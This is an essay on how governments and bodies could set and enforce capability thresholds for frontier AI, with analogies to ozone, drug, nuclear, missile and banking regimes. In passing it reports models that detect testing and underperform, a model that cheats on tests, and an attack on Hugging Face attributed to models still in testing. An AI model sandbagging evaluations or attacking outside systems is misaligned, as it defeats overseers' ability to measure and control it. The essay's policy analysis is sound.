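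This is a question about the burden of proof, and advocates of regulation already disagree about it. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who made the 10^21 proposal, want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, so they would treat a model that nobody can measure as over the threshold.

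METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable and probably a better guide than any one of the figures. But a developer facing a legal duty would want to know why the judgement should bind it, especially if other experts had weighed the same evidence differently.

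### Two test conditions

METR had difficulty deciding how to score what the model had done. OpenAI and ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks of general intelligence, have disagreed about the conditions under which a model should take a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

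A model plays the ARC-AGI-3 games through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and returns its moves. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders objected to the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

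ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from 17.5% to 62.7% across six reasoning settings with the standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning the testers allowed. If a legal threshold lay anywhere between 63% and 96%, Astra would exceed it at every setting with the memory-managing harness and at none with the standard one.

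ARC Prize regards the two scores as measuring different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labelled. This works well for a leaderboard, although the labels are sometimes lost when others report the scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the press, including The Next Web, had set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A regulator can't settle a dispute over a threshold by publishing both scores, because it has to decide whether a duty applies.

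ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but the same choice arises in tests that do. For those, OpenAI's position seems better, because an attacker would use the model with all its features switched on, and a test that switches them off will understate the threat. But while a company benefits from showing its model at its best on an intelligence benchmark, it benefits from a weaker result on a test that could delay a release. It could defend the minimal harness by appealing to fairness between companies.

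### What became of the Seoul plan

Governments once intended to work on shared thresholds. On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They named two of these capabilities, meaningfully assisting non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. The United States took part. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

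The ministers had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025, less than nine months later. A government could fulfil that ambition without ever agreeing to a threshold. The criteria were also broad, and included a model's capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the wider system it might become part of. The list reasonably covers what matters to risk, but it gives little help in setting a threshold, because two governments could weigh the items differently and both be faithful to the text.

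The Paris summit did not adopt a shared threshold. Its declaration commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but it did not take up the ministers' plan, and neither did the New Delhi declaration a year later. The companies' parallel pledge at Seoul had a firmer deadline and led to published frameworks, so the thresholds now in use for dangerous capabilities are mostly the companies' own.

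If the signatories of the Paris Call build the common evaluation framework they promised, it could settle how to score a model that cheats and which harness to use. They would still have to agree on which result means a developer must stop.

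## What frontier models change

Most companies that use or sell AI don't have to deal with disputes about capability thresholds. A firm with a hiring filter or a customer-service chatbot can follow ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023 for managing AI inside an organisation. To meet it, the firm must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep improving its procedures. An outside auditor can certify that the firm meets the standard. The standard doesn't set a capability level at which a product becomes too dangerous to build.

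The main trouble with such standards is that there are so many. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and says that firms don't know which to comply with or whom to hire to check their compliance. This is close to a coordination problem, since a firm gives up little by adopting whichever standard its customers recognise, so a non-binding forum suits it well. Frontier models differ from hiring filters in five ways, not all of which favour a binding body.

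### Pace

Frontier models change much faster than a hiring filter, which does much the same job at the end of a year as at the beginning. OpenAI's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. One set of games is a narrow measure, but progress in programming has been fast too. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral source. But METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times.

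Part of the growth comes from larger training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade. Another part comes from efficiency, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. These efficiency gains cause a compute threshold to become outdated.

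California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations. If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, a capability that needs exactly 10^26 today will fall below the threshold almost immediately, and one that needs m times as many will fall below it after log m / log f years.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | A capability that now needs 2 × 10^26 | A capability that now needs 10^27 |
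|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| Ninefold | 3.8 months | 1.0 years |

The threefold row is closest to the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, since a tenfold fall in cost every two years is about 3.2-fold a year. If cheaper chips account for some of that fall, the number of operations fell more slowly, and the twofold row may be more accurate. Sixfold is fast but conceivable, and threefold would become ninefold if AI also doubled the speed of research into efficiency. The range is wide because researchers estimate the rate by comparing models that differ in their data and much else. A rate measured on general text also may not apply to tasks such as helping someone work with a pathogen.

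A fixed compute threshold also covers too many models as training runs grow. At fourfold growth a year, the largest runs would be about 18 times bigger after 2.1 years. Routine new models would then exceed 10^26 FLOP, while a copy of an older, dangerous model made with less compute would still fall below it.

Somebody therefore has to revise the number every year or so. A non-binding forum can do this quickly, but a treaty with the number in its text could be out of date before enough states had ratified it. A binding body could keep up only if its members let it change the number without a new ratification each time.

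### A few developers in two countries

Frontier developers are so few that each one's compliance with a standard matters, whereas one chatbot seller in a thousand could ignore a standard with little effect on the others. It seems premature to conclude, as Alberto does in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. The article also cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

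Even fewer companies make the hardware. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that a verification system would need the consent of relatively few players.

A non-binding agreement is easier to start when few companies are involved. Their chief executives can negotiate directly, and each company can see what the others release and respond. But one developer that carries on can take away most of what the others gain by holding back, so each has something close to a veto. Even a voluntary agreement may need government support. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" without it, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

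A binding body would need only the United States and China as members to cover nearly all frontier development, but either country could block its creation.

### Damage before release

6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that the July attack on Hugging Face came from two models OpenAI was still testing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

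Companies can test a chatbot in private without endangering anyone else, so rules for ordinary products can reasonably begin when the product reaches the market. Rules that begin at that point would not cover the July attack. The Council of Europe's treaty largely would not cover it either, because it excludes research and development.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a rule under which a developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company renting out the computers would check this notification before granting access. The weakness is that some developers own their data centres, so a government inspector would have to make the check instead.

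The risk that a model causes harm before its release is a clearer reason for a binding rule than the pace of development or its concentration in a few companies. Customers cannot require a certificate for a model that is not for sale, and a company that uses its best model only internally loses no sales by skipping safeguards.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

Outsiders need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased frontier model, whereas an employer who buys a hiring filter can test it on old applications. Even the developer may not understand what it has built. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate to prove anything reliably to another party. It also says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

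Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious attempt so far to solve this without a law. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of ongoing access an employee has, so that they could examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI promised to do the same. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for letting evaluators in, but says that neither has delivered full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that a law could define a risk report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. In his view, Anthropic already writes one safety document for California and another that it takes more seriously.

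Access to a model's training and its use inside the company matters because some models can detect when they are being tested. An evaluator who has this access as well as test results is more likely to notice if a model performed below its ability.

Technical methods could replace some of the trust. With confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, a developer and an evaluator run code that both have reviewed, and the evaluator learns the result without seeing the model. The Board warns that some states might be able to break this protection. It also reports that expert estimates for building verification into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even a secure record that a test took place would not show whether the model performed as well as it could.

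A non-binding forum can develop these methods, but somebody needs a right of access if a developer refuses to use them. Without that right, the developer can withhold evidence that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A regulator can order a faulty product off the market, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the developer's safeguards.

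Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Amodei's estimate that Chinese models lag by six to twelve months also roughly indicates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. But some Chinese models are closed, some open-weight models are American, and the estimate comes from a competitor. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, though it wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, where a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

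A lag this short makes the threshold problem worse. If the compute needed to match a model falls threefold each year, a developer that follows six to twelve months later needs between 58% and 33% of the original operations. If the first model took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the later one could take as few as 0.5 × 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it.

The spread of frontier capabilities is a reason for a binding decision before a model's weights are public, because no later decision can undo the release. But the decision would have to come within months. If a body takes a year to rule on a closed model, developers outside its jurisdiction may have published a comparable one by then. After that, governments can do more good by sharing warnings and preparing defences, and most of that work doesn't require a binding body.

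### Pledges under competitive pressure

Anthropic's 2026 safety policies include both promises that are easy to keep and promises that are hard to keep. In February, the company set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It met this goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic judged its own success, but it had a strong commercial reason to want the system, which protects a product it sells.

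That same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the kind of commitment that can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is defensible for a company that expects a careless rival to take its place. But if every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

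Companies can resist this pressure, however. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which it says had "a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It says the delay let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. Amodei acknowledges, in notes summarised in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), that smaller research projects continued and will recover part of the lost time. Even so, neither company would have paused if it were in a simple prisoner's dilemma.

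A better measure of the pressure is the difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require of everyone. It now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on future models, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to mandate 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and each depends on help from the one before. A 14-day wait would cut the number of generations per year by about 10%, and a 60- to 90-day wait would cut it by 33% to 43%. Amodei says the wait may lengthen over time, so the difference could partly reflect a cautious start. But a company that believed in the longer wait and feared its rivals would also act this way.

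### What the developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research if that became necessary. Their reason was that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 soon afterwards.

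The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one.

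Amodei's September essay was more specific, proposing embedded evaluators first, then common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with an outline for American legislation. The outline includes risk assessments before training or internal use and a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

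OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for shared capability thresholds that developers may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company concedes that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment", but doesn't name anyone to exercise it.

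These appeals are consistent with an enforcement problem, but also with a milder one. In the restraint table, a party whose rival complies still gains by cheating. If mutual compliance were worth 5 to each party instead of 3, a party whose rival complied would do better to comply too, since cheating would bring only 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side is willing to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable information might be enough without penalties.

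OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This sounds like an assurance problem, and embedded evaluators could provide the missing information. Amodei sees more of an enforcement problem, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He is probably closer to the truth, because a lasting lead in AI could be worth far more than a share in a safer industry. But a company that would cheat can make the same public statements as one that only wants reassurance. A clearer test would be whether companies still cut corners after evaluators confirm that their rivals are holding back, which evaluators have not yet done.

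Between governments the difficulty looks more like deadlock. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

### The suspicion that the appeals serve the firms

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, told readers that the November plan would let the incumbents write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complained that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have power over it. The timing also gives some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. A reputation for caution or a claim that its product is dangerously powerful can help a company sell shares, and Alberto mentions readers who took the September essay for marketing before the sale.

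The capture argument has some weaknesses. Rules that apply only to frontier laboratories would exempt most start-ups, probably including Le Pogam's, although they would raise the cost of becoming a frontier laboratory. The delay to Anthropic's next model also gives its rivals at least six extra weeks. The companies' motives don't determine whether the competitive pressure exists. A developer may want a rule because it helps against new entrants and still be unable to follow it unless its competitors do too.

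Other critics think the proposals ask too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, replied to the November essay that laws are better than blog posts. If he is right about the danger, the companies may be asking for the mildest rules that would still make them look responsible.

*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes how Amodei combines his calls for restraint with support for tighter limits on chip sales to China. That part of the programme deserves more suspicion than the waiting period, because it would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors while doing Anthropic little harm. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". The waiting period deserves less suspicion because it holds back Anthropic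 itself every time it trains a better model.

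## How existing bodies settle disputed thresholds

OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds does not specify who would interpret them. Governments in other fields have had to choose someone, and their arrangements differ widely. A majority of states can tighten a limit on ozone-destroying chemicals or reclassify a drug, and the minority has to comply. Missile exporters and bank regulators have mostly kept to their numerical thresholds since the late 1980s, though no international law obliges them to. These two cases are evidence against the view that thresholds need a binding body.

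### Ozone: a majority that binds the minority

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits how much of certain chemicals each country may produce and consume. Its parties can use an adjustment to change the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

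Adjustments start from the work of expert panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties must try for consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The result binds every party, normally six months after formal notice of it. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government that can't accept an adjustment has to leave the treaty, on a year's notice.

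The original rule required the support of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Rich countries consumed most of these chemicals in 1987, so the rule gave them a lot of influence. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, later replaced the consumption test with the double majority, which gave each group a veto.

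The 2007 dispute over hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) may have been the parties' hardest test of this procedure. Industry had adopted HCFCs as a less harmful replacement for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) describes six rival proposals for ending their use sooner. The treaty's technology panel favoured an earlier phase-out, but Kuwait thought it unrealistic, given urban growth in Asia and the lack of alternatives, and China pointed to the cost.

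Much of the argument was about the baseline, the level of use from which each developing country would measure its cuts. The United States proposed 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. The choice mattered because a country whose use was 100 in 2008 and grew by 10% a year would get a baseline of 105 from the earlier years and 115.5 from the later ones. A closed group negotiated for four days and agreed on the last evening that developing countries would get the later baseline in exchange for larger cuts.

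Under UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, developing countries would freeze their use at the baseline in 2013, cut it by 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and end it in 2030 apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Developed countries would end their use in 2020. Both end dates were ten years earlier than before. The parties also agreed that the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which developed countries pay into, would have enough money to cover developing countries' extra costs. According to IISD (2008), the adjustment became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting.

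Amendments have been much slower. By the 2007 meeting, only 132 of the 191 parties had ratified the amendment they had agreed in Beijing eight years earlier. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced HCFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, but the parties did not agree to an amendment until 2016. A frontier AI treaty built this way could revise a compute threshold within months but might need years to cover a danger its drafters had missed.

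Even the fast route may be too slow for AI. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, with eleven years between the last two. A compute threshold would probably need a new number every year, unlike limits on ozone-depleting chemicals.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have also had to decide individual cases, and this has been difficult. Developed countries were to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical" uses with no technically or economically feasible alternative. Governments nominate their own critical uses, a technical committee assesses them, and the parties decide. In November 2003 the parties could not agree, and for the first time they had to call an extraordinary meeting. At that meeting, in March 2004, they allowed exemptions for one year and limited new production for them to 30%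 of each country's 1991 level. They needed a second extraordinary meeting to settle the exemptions for 2006. Deciding whether a use is "critical" takes judgement, as does deciding what counts as a "serious incident". A binding treaty and good experts did not make that judgement easy, but the treaty gave the parties a forum where they had to keep negotiating until they reached a decision.

The voting rule explains only part of the treaty's success. Louise du Toit's *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (2023) gives several other reasons. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses that trade. Only three developing countries signed at the start, and China, India and Brazil joined after the parties set up the fund. American producers, already under strict rules at home, wanted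 the same rules for foreign competitors, and firms such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. Amodei similarly wants a law that holds his rivals to a longer waiting period. But unlike DuPont, a developer told not to build a more capable model may have nothing else to sell.

### Drugs: expert advice and a close vote

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides which substances fall under international control and how strictly. Each drug convention has several schedules, and a substance's schedule determines the controls that states must apply to it. In a single vote, the Commission therefore decides where the threshold lies, which side of it a substance falls on, and which controls follow.

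The World Health Organization usually proposes changes to international drug controls, after its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence has reviewed the evidence. The 53 member states of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can then accept or reject the advice. Under the 1961 Single Convention, which covers cannabis and opiates, a simple majority of those voting is enough. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a decision needs two-thirds of all members, or 36 votes. Decisions under both conventions also bind states that have no seat on the Commission.

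A state that objects to a decision under the 1961 convention has 90 days to ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review it, but cannot opt out. The 1971 convention allows a partial opt-out if a state declares within 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying every new control, though it must still apply a minimum set.

In January 2019, WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations on cannabis. The one that attracted the most attention was to remove cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention, the category for drugs with the strictest controls. Cannabis had been there for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis related substances* (2020), from the UN drugs office UNODC, describes nearly two years of consultation, in which more than 600 experts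 from over 100 countries attended meetings on the recommendations. On 2 December 2020 the Commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, and the proposal would have failed on a tie if one supporter had voted against it.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Decision 63/17* (2020) records that the United States, India and most western European members voted in favour. The Transnational Institute, an advocacy group that opposes prohibition, reports in *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* that Russia had organised a bloc, including 15 voting members, against any change. Those states argued that a change would cause confusion. The Commission did not follow the other recommendations, and cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the basic controls on it continued.

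Whether cannabis has medical uses is largely an empirical question, but how strictly to control a drug with both uses and harms is partly a question of values, on which WHO has no special authority. The Commission's procedure doesn't separate the two. A state can vote against the recommendation without saying whether it disputes the evidence or dislikes the policy, and the public record shows only the vote. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that politics defeated the science.

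The same roll-call also shows how little a binding classification may achieve once a government stops agreeing with it. Canada and Uruguay, which both voted with the majority, had already legalised recreational cannabis, although the convention limits the drug to medical and scientific purposes. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the conventions, has criticised them for this, but neither has reversed its law. The Commission had authority to settle how the treaty classifies cannabis, but nobody could force Canada to enforce the treaty's limits.

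### Nuclear safeguards: a vote on one state's conduct

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement, under which the country declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check the declaration. Under Article XII of the agency's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board has 35 member states and needs only a majority of those present and voting to find non-compliance. It must then call on the country to correct the breach and must report it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

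The agency does have numerical thresholds. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much weapon-ready material within a month. These figures determine how often inspectors visit. Neither the figures nor the statute defines non-compliance, so the Board has to judge which failures are serious enough to count as non-compliance.

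In November 2003 the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had for years failed to declare work on enrichment and reprocessing. The facts were not much in doubt, but the agency's Board held off on a finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report the matter to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December, three years after the Director General's report.

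The Board treated South Korea differently. In 2004 the country admitted that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The small quantities and the government's cooperation are respectable reasons for the difference. But South Korea was also an American ally, and without a written definition of non-compliance, nobody can show that the Board applied the same standard to both cases.

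A state can't opt out of a non-compliance finding by the IAEA Board, but it can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The Board also can't control what others do with its decisions. On 12 June 2025 it again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, with Russia and China voting against. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. The vote was hardly the cause, since Israel had its own reasons and intelligence, but a body that makes determinations about a dangerous technology has to expect governments to use them to justify what they were already planning.

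### Missiles: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

Seven industrial countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporters, in 1987. It now has 35 members and no treaty, secretariat or court. Members promise a "strong presumption" against exporting any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was meant to reflect the smallest theatres of war in which someone might use one.

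Any partner may propose a change to the guidelines or to the list of controlled equipment, but all must agree. Each government then applies the guidelines through its own export law and makes the final decision on every sale. A government that wants to make an exception can issue the licence, so a formal opt-out would be pointless.

India and Russia gave their BrahMos cruise missile a stated range of 290 kilometres, just under the threshold. Russia was in the regime at the time, but India was not. The stated range is some evidence that the threshold affected what companies build, and that designers can easily stay below a threshold without giving up much of the capability it is meant to limit.

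The partners have disagreed about measurement too. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile called Black Shaheen. The United States objected that it fell into the restricted category, because a missile that flies less than 300 kilometres with a heavy load may fly further with a lighter one. Britain and France went ahead with the sale. The partners later agreed on fuller definitions of range and payload, which helped with the next case but came too late to affect this one. Testers who disagree about which harness to give a model face much the same question of whether to count what a system does as delivered or what its owner could get it to do.

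A leading state has also changed a threshold on its own. The United States wanted to sell large surveillance drones that exceeded both limits, and spent more than two years trying to persuade its partners to relax the rule for slow aircraft. After failing to get consensus, it announced in July 2020 that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. This matches Guzman and Meyer's description of amendment by leading states almost exactly, with the drawback that the United States had a commercial interest in the change.

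The regime worked, as far as it did, because few countries could make such missiles and most of those countries were members. American law also gave it some force by authorizing sanctions on foreign companies that sold controlled missile technology. It failed where suppliers stayed outside the regime. North Korea sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, among others, and the United States twice imposed sanctions over Chinese missile transfers to Pakistan in the early 1990s.

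### Banks: capital ratios without a treaty

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, sets minimum capital requirements for international banks. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The committee's first accord, in 1988, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Under its charter, the committee's decisions have no legal force, but members wrote the ratio into their own laws, and so did many non-member countries.

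The Basel Committee's staff and working groups draft a standard and publish it for comment. The members then decide by consensus, and a group of central-bank governors and heads of supervision endorses the major decisions. National legislators and regulators then write the standard into domestic rules, which can take years.

Basel fits Abbott's scheme poorly, because its capital ratios are as precise as a treaty's but carry almost no international obligation. Several things made up for the weak obligation. Banks that lend across borders need the trust of other banks and foreign regulators. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard, which left Japan and the others facing the prospect of British and American rules for any bank that wanted to do business in London or New York. Once a ratio is in national law, it also becomes binding on banks, and a regulator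 can close a bank that falls below it.

The committee has had as much trouble with measuring risk as with the ratio. Since 2004 its standards have let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their assets, and a bank that estimates lower risk needs less capital. In 2013 the committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. It found that differences in their practices could move a bank's reported ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

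The remedy was a floor that limited how much capital banks could save by using their own models. Suppose the committee's standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 100 and the bank's own model gives 60. If required capital is 8% of those assets, the bank needs 8 by the first method and 4.8 by the second. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard figure, it must count at least 72.5 and so needs 5.8. In March 2016 the committee suggested a floor between 60% and 90%. European governments whose banks relied heavily on their own models wanted a low floor or none, and the Americans wanted a high one. The governors postponed a meeting in January 2017 because there was no deal, and agreed on 72.5% that December.

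A similar rule might suit frontier AI, where developers also run most of the tests that determine their own obligations. A regulator could let a developer argue that its model is less dangerous than a standard test indicates, but limit how far below the test result the assessed risk could go.

The 2017 agreement also shows how long a soft standard can take to go into effect. The committee planned to phase in the floor by 2027, then delayed this to 2028 during the pandemic. The EU started phasing it in in January 2025 and scheduled the full floor for 2030. American regulators published a draft in 2023 and, after heavy opposition from banks, announced a year later that they would weaken it.

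The committee also grades its members' laws. In December 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of its four grades, partly because the EU exempted many derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge. Investors and other regulators learned something useful from the grade, but the EU kept the exemption because it judged cheap hedging for its companies more important than a better grade.

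### The European Commission and frontier models

The EU AI Act covers every step, from setting a threshold to imposing penalties, for companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute or learning that a model will meet it.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses none. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. Righetti and the treaty advocates disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, and this rule places it on the developer for models above the threshold.

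Below the EU AI Act's compute threshold, the Commission has to show that a model poses systemic risk. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to apply criteria in an annex to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results, and the number of users. A developer may ask for a reassessment from six months after the designation if it has objective new reasons.

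Classification requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, but it doesn't ban the model. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand documents, test the model directly or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

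The Commission can also change the threshold by a delegated act, without taking a new law through Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this power as a model for a wider regime. Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council each have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the change, and the Council needs a qualified majority. No single country can stop the change or opt out of it. If neither body objects, the threshold can change in a few months, somewhat faster than an ozone adjustment.

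Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, want to stop the largest training runs. Their proposal for setting the compute threshold is useful even to people who don't share that aim. They would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. These adjustments would keep efficiency gains from making the threshold obsolete, but any disagreement about how to run the tests would also affect the threshold.

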